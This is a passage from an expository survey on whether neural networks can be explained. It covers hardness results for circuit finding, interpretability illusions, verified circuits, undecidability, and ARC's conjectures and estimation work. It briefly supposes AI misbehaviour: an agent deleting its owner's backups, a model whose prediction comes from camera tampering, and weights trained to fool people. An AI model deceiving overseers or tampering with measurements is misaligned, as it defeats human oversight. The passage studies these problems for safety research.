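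Researchers can also find a circuit quickly if it doesn't have to be the smallest one. A *quasi-minimal* circuit reproduces the network's output and contains at least one known breaking point, a neuron whose removal changes the output. Its other neurons may be unnecessary.

A researcher can find a working circuit in a network with 40 removable neurons in at most 40 tests, even though those neurons form 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, different sets. The researcher removes the neurons one after another, in any order, and tests the output each time. Removing all 40 destroys the output, so it must change at some point. The researcher then puts the last neuron back and has a working circuit that breaks if that neuron is removed. A binary search takes only about six tests. The researcher removes the first 20 neurons, then tries the first 30 if the output didn't change or the first 10 if it did, and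 so on.

Adolfi and colleagues point out that a huge number of candidates, such as the 2³⁰⁰ sets of neurons in a 300-neuron network, doesn't by itself make a problem intractable.

The search is fast, but it can return a circuit that explains very little. If the first neuron in the researcher's order is essential, the search stops at once and returns all 40 neurons, which still fit the definition of a quasi-minimal circuit.

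Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four grades of minimality and illustrate them with a toy network. It has two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, and six parts:

- Part 1 copies y.
- Parts 2 and 3 both copy x.
- Parts 4 and 5 both report whether x and y differ.
- Part 6 always outputs 0.

The network outputs 1 if an odd number of its parts are on. The duplicates cancel, so the output always equals y. The whole network is *quasi-minimal*, because removing part 1 breaks it, although part 6 is useless. The circuit of parts 1, 2 and 3 is *locally minimal*, because removing any one of them breaks it, although removing parts 2 and 3 together does not. Parts 2 and 4 form a *subset-minimal* circuit, because no smaller selection of them works. Part 1 alone is *cardinally minimal*, because it is the smallest circuit that works.

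The toy network also shows that a circuit can match a network on every input without being the only explanation. The network contains one circuit that copies y and another that computes y from x and a value indicating whether x and y differ. Both give the correct output on every input.

A few other questions become manageable if the researcher narrows them enough. For example, it is generally hard to decide whether the network's output on an input stays the same no matter which few neurons are removed from a chosen group. But a group of ten neurons has only 1,024 subsets, so a researcher can test them all however large the rest of the network is.

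### Explanations that hold only where someone tested them

A circuit can pass every test on a researcher's examples and still differ from the network on other inputs, which researchers call an *interpretability illusion*. Adolfi and colleagues think the gap between their local and global results partly explains these illusions. The usual automated methods remove one component at a time and leave it out if the output on a set of examples barely changes. These methods run in polynomial time, so they are unlikely to solve the hard problems in general. They are well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits for known inputs, which people then mistake for small circuits that work on every input.

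The explanation is plausible, but complexity theory accounts for only part of it. Agreement on a thousand examples would not guarantee agreement on all the others even if P equalled NP. The theorems also show that researchers have no efficient general way to avoid this problem by finding a small circuit that works on every input.

Testing a learned model on more examples may not prove that it computes exactly the intended function. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) studies how many labelled examples such a proof requires. For some circuits built from simple threshold units, allowing one more unit than necessary can make that number grow exponentially with the number of inputs. A very low error rate can also leave many errors. A model with a hundred yes-or-no inputs that errs on one in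 a billion input combinations still errs on about 10²¹ of them.

Local explanations can be harder to compute than global ones. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) shows this for explanations in terms of input features. For a neural network, finding the smallest set of features that guarantees one particular decision is Sigma-2-complete. Finding the smallest set that determines all its decisions is in coNP, an easier class where one counterexample is enough to prove that the answer is no.

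The difference arises because a researcher can check a circuit for one input with a single run, while a claim that three features guarantee a decision covers every possible value of all the other features, and so a huge number of inputs. There can also be exponentially many minimal sets of features for one decision, but only one minimal set works for all decisions, and it consists of every feature that ever makes a difference. That set is easier to identify, but it may include nearly all the features and tell people little.

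*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) relaxes the requirement. Its global explanation only has to preserve a network's decisions with a given average probability, measured on a fixed dataset. An algorithm can then find a set of features from which nothing more can be removed in polynomial time, even for neural networks. The local version remains NP-hard. The result is useful, but the guarantee covers only inputs in the dataset, and illusions arise on inputs outside it.

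### Circuits with guarantees

Researchers have started to prove that circuits are faithful over whole ranges of inputs. Hadad and colleagues join a network and a candidate circuit into one larger network that gives both the same input. They use a verifier, a program that proves facts about networks, to show that no input in a given range makes the two outputs differ by more than a set tolerance. The range might contain every image that differs from a given photograph only by small changes to its pixels.

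They compared this with the usual method of testing sample images, using small vision networks. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, only 46.5% of the circuits that the usual method found stayed faithful throughout the range. The figure was 19.2% for handwritten digits and 9.5% for images from an aircraft-taxiing task. All the circuits from the proof-based method stayed faithful, by construction. They were only slightly larger, averaging about 19 components on CIFAR-10 against 16 for the usual method. But finding one took nearly 50 minutes on average, compared with about a quarter of a second for the usual method.

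These figures are good evidence that interpretability illusions are common, at least in networks of this kind. They also show that the illusions can sometimes be avoided, though with a trade-off. The guarantee still covers only small changes to chosen images, a small part of all possible inputs.

Somani (2026) studied a language model about the size of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*. The task was to close a quotation with the right kind of mark, as in OpenAI's experiment with sparse models. Somani proved that a circuit with three connections gives the right answer on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed set, and that each connection is necessary for some of them. The checks took 67 seconds.

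However, the proof is about a model that Somani first had to alter. The changes included removing a standard operation that rescales activations and replacing some attention heads, the components that move information between words, with short programs that a person can read. For closing brackets, a task that calls for the same method with different symbols, the only exact circuit that Somani extracted needed all 144 attention heads. So the work shows that people can build a language model with a circuit they can verify, but it is weak evidence that ordinary training produces one.

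Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a different guarantee. A circuit for recognising crocodiles can change when a researcher swaps a few of the example photographs, which suggests that it partly reflects the examples rather than the concept. They repeatedly delete random examples, search for a circuit again, and keep only the components that turn up consistently. They can then prove, at a chosen level of confidence, that this selection would stay the same after a certain number of changes to the examples. On new kinds of images, their circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones. But a stable circuit can still be unfaithful, because the search may make the same mistake every time.

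The strongest guarantees don't yet apply to large models. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that work like that of Hadad and colleagues is still limited to small models because proof techniques are hard to scale to modern language models.

### Does the worst case matter for trained networks?

Hardness theorems are about the worst case. They imply that no fast algorithm finds the smallest circuit in every network, but a fast algorithm might still succeed on the networks that training produces. Someone designed the network in the museum proof to encode a hard problem, and no one has shown that training on text or photographs tends to produce similar networks.

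Experience with other NP-complete problems gives some reason for optimism. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. Programs called SAT solvers can often solve this problem for very large formulas, and engineers use them to check chip designs. Because the local circuit problem is NP-complete, researchers can translate it into satisfiability and use a SAT solver on it. Hadad and colleagues did something similar with another NP-complete problem. Their solver calculated a lower bound on the size of a circuit, and in some runs the simple one-at-a-time method had found a circuit of exactly that size, which meant that no smaller circuit existed.

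Evidence also suggests that circuits share features that a search can exploit. *MechRL* (2026) describes a program that learned by trial and error to find circuits in a language model by removing connections. After training on twelve behaviours, it found faithful circuits for behaviours it had not been trained on, without a new search for each. If every behaviour were an unrelated hard problem, we wouldn't expect training on some to help with others. But these circuits aren't guaranteed to be the smallest, or to match the model on all inputs.

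Adolfi and colleagues are less hopeful. They accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easy, but they think the experiments so far count against it. Existing methods often disagree, miss smaller circuits, and return circuits that don't behave like the network. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that the worst case gives a lower bound on the difficulty researchers meet in practice.

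That last claim is too strong. A theorem about the hardest networks can't set a minimum on the computation needed for typical ones, and the failure of today's methods may only show that the methods are poor. The pessimists have a better argument about the global problem, which is to find a small circuit that is faithful on every input. The translation into satisfiability works for circuits on known inputs, but theorists believe that no efficient translation exists for Sigma-2-complete problems, so the success of SAT solvers is little help with the global problem. Even the local problem could produce a formula far beyond the capacity of any solver if the network has a trillion weights.

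The theorems give a good reason not to expect one fast method that always finds the smallest faithful circuit. Only experiments can show how often a good method would fail on trained networks. The worst case matters most if somebody might deliberately build a network that is hard to explain, because the proofs effectively show how to do it.

### Questions that no algorithm can settle

All the problems so far can be solved with enough computation, but in 1936 Alan Turing proved that some problems cannot be solved by any amount of computation. His best-known example, now called the halting problem, is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever.

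Suppose a program H could always determine correctly whether a given program would stop on a given input. Someone could then write a program D that reads the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. If H outputs yes, D runs forever, and if H outputs no, D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicted. H is wrong in this case, so no program can always be correct. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no problem *undecidable* when no program can answer it correctly for every input.

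Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in the early 1950s. Rice's theorem covers any property of what a program computes, as opposed to how its text is written, that some programs have and others don't. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has such a property.

No safety detector can always tell whether a program will ever print the word "attack". If one could, a programmer could use it to find out whether any other program stops, by writing a new program that runs the other one with its printing switched off and then prints "attack". The new program prints the word if and only if the other one stops, so the detector would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

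Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a fixed neural network with inputs of limited length. Such a network has finitely many possible inputs and finishes computing on each after a known number of steps, so someone could in principle establish what it will do by trying them all. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, this takes about a million runs. For a language model with 50,000 possible word fragments and prompts of 1,000 fragments, the number of prompts has 4,699 digits. Trying them all is hopeless, but the problem is intractable rather than undecidable.

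Transformer encoders are networks that read a text and give a verdict on it. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines the problem of deciding whether any text makes a given encoder answer yes. Many practical questions take this form, such as whether a spam filter ever accepts a message that contains every known warning sign. The problem is undecidable for an idealised class of encoders that accept texts of any length and calculate with unlimited precision, but it becomes decidable if the text has a maximum length.

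It is also decidable if the encoder stores each number in a fixed number of bits, as real computers normally do. The encoder can then distinguish only finitely many positions in a text, so its position codes eventually repeat. But Sälzer and colleagues proved that the problem can still be hard for NEXPTIME, a class that allows solutions exponentially longer than the problem itself. Theorists have proved that no polynomial-time algorithm solves NEXPTIME-hard problems, so this result, unlike most of the others, would stand even if P equaled NP.

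Rice's theorem could apply to an AI agent that can run indefinitely and keep notes in unlimited memory. Sälzer and colleagues cite proofs that idealised transformers that generate text can carry out any computation a computer can. In such an agent, the network acts as a fixed set of rules and the notes as working memory. No algorithm could then decide, for all such agents, whether an agent will ever delete its owner's backups.

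Real agents have finite disks and run for a finite time. If an agent must stop after a million steps, its owner can in principle find out what it would do in any situation by running it in a copy of that situation. A finite disk also makes the halting problem decidable, because an agent that returns to exactly the same state, with no new input, must repeat itself forever. But a one-terabyte disk has 2 to the power of eight trillion possible states, so this doesn't help in practice.

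Undecidability also differs from a lack of explanation, because people can fully understand a program and still be unable to predict what it will do. For example, a ten-line program might search the whole numbers for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture and stop if it finds one. Any programmer can explain what the program does and why, but nobody will know whether it stops until someone settles the conjecture.

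Rice's theorem rules out a method that gives the right answer for every program, but it doesn't rule out proofs about a particular program. Some arguments require a stronger result, including those in which the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy uses impossibility results to argue that AI is dangerous. A checker may answer "don't know" in difficult cases, and a developer can refuse to use any agent that the checker doesn't approve. The developer can also design the agent to make the proof easy. If the agent has no permission to write to the disk that holds the backups, and the permission system works, it can't delete them, and the developer can know this without understanding the network.

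## Theory on whether a short explanation exists

Even an unlimited search for a short explanation of a network fails if none exists. Mathematicians have an exact measure of how short a description can be, and they can prove that almost no possible table of answers has a short one. But training doesn't pick tables at random, and most of what researchers can say about trained networks is still conjecture.

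### Counting short programs

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, because a one-line program prints it. Switching programming languages changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, because a program can include a translator from one language to another.

Consider networks that take 20 yes-or-no inputs and give one yes-or-no answer. A full table of such a network's answers has 2²⁰ rows, so it is a string of N = 1,048,576 bits. Programs are strings of bits too, and there are not many short ones. There is one string of length zero, two of length one, four of length two, and so on, so the number of programs with at most L bits is

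$$1+2+4+\dots+2^{L}=2^{L+1}-1$$

A program that saves more than 10 bits on a table has at most N − 11 bits. There are fewer than 2 to the power of N − 10 such programs, and each prints at most one table. Since there are 2 to the power of N tables, the share with such a program is less than

$$\frac{2^{N-10}}{2^{N}}=\frac{1}{1{,}024}$$

So fewer than one table in 1,024 has a description more than 10 bits shorter than the table itself. Fewer than one in a million has a description more than 20 bits shorter, and 20 bits is only 0.002% of the table.

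The proof doesn't identify these tables, and no general method can. Suppose a program could compute the Kolmogorov complexity of any string. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above a billion bits. But that program would itself be far shorter than a billion bits, so the string's complexity would also have to be below a billion bits, which is a contradiction. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin used a similar argument to show that every fixed set of consistent axioms has a limit, in bits, and that no proof from those axioms can establish that a particular string's complexity exceeds it. A researcher can therefore show that a huge network has a short description by writing one down, but should not expect anyone to prove that it has none.

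### What the training recipe leaves out

A developer who repeats a training run exactly gets the same weights, so the training code, the data and the random seed (the number that fixes every random choice) completely describe the network. For a language model, this description may not be short, because the training text can take up more space than the weights. But *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself and had no training data. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a seed in principle determine everything about it.

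This recipe explains very little. Someone who wants to know why AlphaZero moved its bishop learns only that a lot of practice led to weights that favoured the move.

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run, so theorists also study versions with a time limit. ARC guesses that a useful account of AlphaZero might be a series of programs, starting with the short, slow recipe and continuing with longer, faster ones.

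Kolmogorov complexity also counts noise as well as structure. The million answers in the zip-file example take over 400,000 bits to store, yet one sentence (one in ten is yes, at random) describes everything systematic about them. *Sophistication* is the length of the shortest program that captures the systematic part and leaves a remainder that looks random. This is closer to what people want from an explanation. A network could have high Kolmogorov complexity and still be easy to explain, apart from arbitrary details that need no explanation.

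In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording argue that a network trained to recognise objects is much easier to understand through the code that makes it than through its finished connections. A programmer can define such a network and how it learns in fewer than 100 lines of code, but after training, its knowledge is spread over millions of weights. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that brains are similar, and that neuroscientists might learn more from the rules of learning and development than from what individual neurons respond to.

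The number of weights is only an upper limit on the length of an explanation, as the odd-or-even network showed. The subject matter is a better reason to expect a long one. A network that recognises a thousand kinds of object must somehow contain what distinguishes each kind from the others, and there may be no short way to describe those differences. Even so, people could consult a long explanation one part at a time, as they look up words in a dictionary that nobody could reduce to one page.

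Some questions about a compact program can also be infeasible to answer. A programmer can explain every step of a 256-bit hash function but may still not know whether any 256-bit input produces an output of all zeros. If the function behaves like a random one, each of the 2²⁵⁶ inputs has one chance in 2²⁵⁶ of producing that output, so the probability that at least one does is about 63%. Nobody has a feasible way to find out whether such an input exists, even though nothing about the program is hidden.

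### The no-coincidence conjecture

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) think trained networks have explanations, though probably not ones that people could read. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) traces this belief to the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who asked why mathematicians are confident about some unproved statements, such as that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π. Gowers's *no-coincidence principle* is that when something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. If 3 made up 11% of the first million digits of π, there would be about 10,000 too many 3s, whereas chance would typically produce a difference of about 300. Mathematicians know of no reason for such an excess, so they don't expect one.

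The reason can be informal rather than a proof. For example, among the primes up to a given number, those that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 tend to slightly outnumber those that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians understand informally why this happens, but the proof that ARC cites depends on strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

A network that predicts text well is also a striking coincidence, because networks with random weights almost never do. ARC expects something in the structure of the weights to explain this. Not all researchers share this intuition, and an informal principle is hard to argue about, so in 2023 ARC formulated a precise conjecture about a simpler kind of object. According to *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC's confidence in its whole agenda depends partly on this conjecture.

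The object is a *reversible circuit*, C, which turns 3n bits into 3n bits using gates that never lose information, so different inputs always give different outputs. The circuit has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, called the verifier, that takes a circuit and a string π and meets two conditions:

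- For every circuit C with property P, there is a string π for which V(C, π) = 1, and the length of π is at most polynomial in the size of C.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, there is no π for which V(C, π) = 1.

The string π plays the part of the explanation, and an output of 1 means that the verifier accepts it.

With n = 10, a circuit has 30 bits, and 2²⁰ of its inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs thoroughly, each of these has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them should do so. The chance that none do is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Yet some circuits have no such inputs, for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

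ARC chose this odd property because simpler ones didn't work. An earlier version of the conjecture was about circuits that output 1 on every input. A verifier could have tested those by trying a few random inputs, without any explanation. In the final version, with n = 100, a tester would need around 2¹⁰⁰ inputs to find a single violation, so sampling doesn't help.

The figure of 99% also matters, because at 100% the conjecture would be equivalent to the claim that NP equals coNP. If that claim were true, every true statement of the form "this problem has no solution" would have a short proof, which most theorists doubt.

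The 1% allowance lets the verifier make some mistakes. Consider a circuit that leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the rest. On average, one case now breaks the property, so the circuit has about a 37% chance of having the property by luck. The verifier must accept every circuit that has it. The untouched bits are the only visible structure, so the verifier has to accept them as an explanation, even for similar circuits that turn out not to have the property. This does no harm as long as such circuits are rare.

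### What a proof or a refutation would mean

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) write in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* that if the conjecture is true, that would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure, which would make interpretability feasible. If it is false, that would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common.

Both conclusions go somewhat further than the conjecture. If it is true, explanations exist and a computer can check them, but they might be impossible to find in practice and unreadable to people. If it is false, every verifier that rejects 99% of random circuits fails on some circuit that has the property, but such circuits could be extremely rare, and training might never produce anything like them.

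ARC has said that a refutation might make it lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense and change direction, unless the conjecture failed for a technical reason unrelated to explanations. The conjecture may never be proved. ARC suspects that, if true, it is independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody can rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. There may be other ways to attack it, though. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* proves that, with a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened version implies much stronger versions of itself. Refuting one of those would also refute either the weakened version or the assumption.

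To bring the conjecture closer to AI, Dunbar and Aaronson replaced the circuits with very wide networks that have random weights. They needed networks whose outputs on different inputs are almost independent, and they proved, using an established approximation, when this happens. The function f inside each neuron must be nonlinear and must average zero over normally distributed inputs. The S-shaped function tanh meets both conditions, but the common rule that turns negative totals into zero has an average above zero. With that rule, two unrelated inputs have a correlation of about 0.32 after one layer, and further layers push it towards 1. Subtracting about 0.4 from the rule's output makes its average zero, so it then meets both conditions.

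Their conjecture concerns networks with n inputs and n outputs. A network has the supposedly rare property if none of the 2ⁿ inputs made up of 1s and −1s gives an output whose numbers are all negative. But as worded, this property isn't rare. With n = 20, there are 1,048,576 inputs, and each has about one chance in 1,048,576 of an all-negative output, so about 37% of random networks would have the property by chance. No verifier could accept all of them while rejecting 99% of random networks. Limiting the property to the first ten outputs would fix this, because a random network's chance of having it would again be about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

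Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true. Even a repaired version would be about untrained networks, which have not learned anything.

### Heuristic explanations and surprise accounting

A proof about a network must allow for every way the network's parts might interact, including interactions that make no real difference. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that this makes proofs unworkable for large networks, and cites work on a small trained model in which shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees.

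ARC would replace proofs with *heuristic explanations*. A heuristic explanation is a best guess that assumes there is no structure except what someone has pointed out. Mathematicians reason this way when they expect a tenth of the digits of π to be 0. Interpretability researchers do so when they trace a curve detector back to a simpler detector and assume that no other neuron cancels the signal. Their explanation can turn out to be wrong if someone later finds such a neuron.

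To compare heuristic explanations, ARC uses *surprise accounting*. It measures surprise in bits, and an event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p), so a coin landing heads has one bit. The total is

$$\text{total surprise}=\text{surprise of the explanation}+\text{surprise of the behaviour, given the explanation}$$

The first term penalizes picking out convenient details. ARC's Jacob Hilton justifies such a penalty by explaining that someone who needs 10 bits to specify a possibility has chosen it from about 1,000, so it should be easy to find about ten that had only a 1% chance of happening.

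ARC's example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. Each half of the circuit processes all eight inputs through seven AND or OR gates, with NOT gates in various places, and a final OR gate combines the two results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise left over | Total |
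|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 bit | 106.25 bits | 107.25 bits |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 bits | 91.17 bits | 107.17 bits |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 bits | 0 bits | 23 bits |

With no explanation, each of the 256 results is like a coin flip, which has one bit of surprise. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of its four possible pairs of inputs, so once someone notices the final OR, each result has only log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits of surprise.

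The pattern of NOT gates covers 15 pairs of matching places in the two halves and takes 15 more bits to describe. By itself, it only raises the chance of TRUE from 75% to about 78%. The last pattern is that wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. This takes seven bits, and together with the pattern of NOT gates it means that one half always outputs the opposite of the other. The result has the form "A or not A", which is always true, so no surprise is left.

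The same calculation applies to a network that has memorised a thousand random answers. Listing the answers takes 1,000 bits and removes 1,000 bits of surprise, so the total doesn't fall. ARC accepts such a list as a good enough explanation when no other explanation has a lower total. These totals can be used to measure how compactly a network can be explained, but they depend on what people find surprising to begin with. The example treats AND and OR gates as equally likely, and the right starting assumption for a trained language model is much less obvious.

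### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center adopted a more concrete test of whether it understands a network. The simplest way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on many random inputs. The center's *Competing with sampling* proposes that an algorithm based on an understanding of the network's structure should estimate the average at least as accurately with the same amount of computation.

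Let M be a network with weights θ that receives a context c and a further input x, and suppose someone wants its average output over all x for a given c. The *matching sampling principle* is that every network architecture has an estimator G, and every set of weights has an explanation π, that together satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big]$$

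The left side is the estimator's squared error, averaged over contexts. The right side is the squared error expected from running the network on 1/ε² random inputs. The estimator must also take no more time than those runs, up to a constant factor. With ε = 0.01, for example, it can take about as long as 10,000 runs. The context is included because without it the question would always be the same, and the explanation could just contain the answer.

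The estimator must also be *mechanistic*, which roughly means that it never assumes that behaviour it hasn't examined resembles behaviour it has. Suppose a network has ten yes-or-no inputs, and nothing known about its structure suggests it ever outputs anything but 0. Someone tests 100 of the 1,024 possible input combinations, and the output is 1 every time. Ordinary sampling estimates the average output as 1. A mechanistic estimator gives 100/1,024, or about 0.1, until it has an explanation that covers the other combinations. ARC admits that it has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the principle is not yet a complete mathematical statement.

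ARC argues for the principle with the example of a circuit that has 100 inputs and should output 1 half the time, but does so only 49% of the time. One possible reason is that several gates share inputs, which the explanation can include. Another is that only ten of the inputs matter, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give a 1. In that case, the explanation lists the ten inputs and the estimator tries the combinations.

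Knowing the structure helps most with rare events. If an event requires three independent things to happen, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 1 in 10¹⁸. Someone who knew this structure could estimate the three probabilities separately with about three million runs in total. Waiting for the event itself would take about 10¹⁸ runs.

The explanation may be as long as the list of weights, and ARC expects it to be as incomprehensible to people as the network itself. The principle could therefore be true of a network with no short explanation. An algorithm could answer questions about the network's average behaviour, but people would be no closer to understanding the network.

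The principle is also only a claim that an explanation exists. A second version, called "train and explain", adds the claim that an algorithm can build the explanation during training, using about as much computation as the training itself. Explanations could exist but be too hard to find, in which case only the first version would be true.

The Alignment Research Center has made progress with networks with random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that works from the weights without running the network. It starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates layer by layer how averages, variances and more complicated correlations change. The accompanying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), tests the method on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. In some cases it matched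 the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It could sometimes estimate the probability of events 100 times too rare for sampling to detect, with an error below 30%.

This result supports the idea that structure can replace sampling, but random networks are the easiest case. The method relies on high-order correlations being small, and training can make particular ones large. ARC suspects that some form of advice could specify which correlations the estimator should track, but it doesn't yet know how to produce this advice for trained networks.

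### Two questions about efficiency

Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), has divided the practical problem into two questions. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* asks one of them, whether finding an explanation takes about as much computation as finding and running the model. A search could look for both at once if explanations were never longer than models, but Christiano gives the Game of Life as a counterexample. Its rules take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but a particular pattern of 250 cells might be what explains some regularity in a long run.

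There may be a way around this. Gliders are small patterns that travel across the grid, and they can cause a regularity only if they appear often enough by chance. Someone who searches for patterns using as much computation as the simulation will therefore find gliders too. Christiano thought it plausible that this holds in general, but had neither a strong argument for it nor a clear counterexample.

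Cryptographic assumptions imply that some networks have properties that no efficient algorithm can detect by inspecting the finished network. This is a worst-case result and doesn't imply that ordinary training produces such networks. The result is one reason ARC plans to build its explanations during training instead of extracting them from the finished weights.

The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* discusses a model that predicts what a camera will show. The model might predict a smiling face because someone is smiling, or because someone has tampered with the camera. The prediction is the same in both cases, so an overseer would need some other way to tell the two causes apart.

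Christiano's hardest example comes from number theory. To test whether a number n is prime, the Fermat test picks a smaller number a and checks whether

$$a^{n}\equiv a \pmod n$$

A number n passes the test for a if aⁿ leaves a remainder of a when divided by n. Primes always pass. For example, 3⁷ is 2,187, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. Most other numbers fail for most choices of a, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass every time. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each of its prime factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. So a number can pass the test for two different reasons.

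For a long time mathematicians had nothing better than the Fermat test, but they now have efficient tests that separate the two cases. Nobody knows an automatic way to get from the Fermat test to a better one. A trained network could likewise contain something like the Fermat test when no one, including its developers, could find the stronger test.

Christiano had no example of two clearly different mechanisms that are known to be impossible to tell apart efficiently. Even so, he gave only about a 20% chance that a suitably general version of the claim "different mechanisms can always be distinguished" is true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering. If the claim is false, a researcher might fully understand how a model works and still have no feasible way to tell which mechanism produced a particular prediction.

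### Objections in 2025 and the plan in 2026

A researcher who left ARC in January 2025 published a sceptical account of its agenda later that year. One objection was to the no-coincidence principle. The Hadamard conjecture is that for every multiple of four there is a square grid with that many rows, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but ARC's staff had looked for a simple reason and found none. The principle therefore committed ARC to the view that either the conjecture is false or everyone has missed a simple reason for it.

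The critic worried mainly about facts that a model picks up from its data. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and nothing inside the model explains why a man of that name became president. An explanation has to take such facts as given. But if it could also take as given that the model behaves well when asked to, it would leave out what people want to know. The critic saw no principled way to decide which facts an explanation may take as given.

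A related problem was how to divide the effort. A model might encode the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting them. A method that rewarded deeper explanations might devote all its effort to working out a theory of gravity that the model never had. The critic gave the full plan about a zero chance of working, while colleagues at ARC usually gave it 10–20%.

By 2026 ARC had changed its answer to these objections. It no longer wanted to treat some of a network's computations as brute facts. It aimed instead for one explanation, about as long as the network, that would cover everything the network computes, so nobody would have to decide which behaviours deserve the effort. Facts about the outside world would come from data. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* justifies treating the network and the world differently on the grounds that training has shaped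 a model's weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nobody has shaped the world that way. Sampling is therefore safe for learning how often people ask for homework help, but not for learning whether a model is honest.

This makes the line clearer but the task more ambitious, because a method now has to explain all of a network's computation. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but gives less than even odds that finding them for neural networks is tractable. He is somewhat optimistic because mathematicians have usually managed to explain by hand the patterns they found by hand, so a computer search that finds more complicated patterns might also find their explanations. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

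The history of mathematics is weak evidence for the second bet, because people notice and publish the patterns they can make sense of. Better evidence would be a trained network whose learned structure ARC could identify and use to beat sampling. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* concedes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

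## Experiments on small networks

If size alone made networks opaque, people could explain small ones completely. Researchers test this by training small networks on narrow tasks, usually from mathematics, and then working out how the networks solve them. When they succeed, they prove that training can produce a network with a compact explanation. This is only weak evidence that language models have compact explanations too, because language models do thousands of different things, most of which have no known formula for researchers to look for. If researchers fail to explain a small network, its size is not the reason.

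### Addition on a circle

Modular addition is like adding hours on a clock, where four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock, except that the clock can have any number of hours. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, trained to add on a clock with 113 hours. On that clock, 70 plus 60 is 17, because 130 minus 113 is 17. The network has roughly 226,000 weights, which a person could read in under three days at one per second.

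The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised those pairs but got most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it started getting nearly all the others right too. Researchers call this kind of delayed improvement *grokking*.

By then the network had learned to add by turning around a circle. Suppose each unit is worth 14/113 of a full turn, or about 44.6 degrees. The number 70 then comes to eight full turns plus 242.1 degrees, and 60 comes to seven full turns plus 156.1 degrees. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, and combines them using a rule from school trigonometry:

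$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

The rule gives (−0.468)(−0.914) − (−0.884)(0.405) ≈ 0.786, which is the cosine of 38.2 degrees. A similar rule gives the sine. The network has now added the two angles and dropped the full turns.

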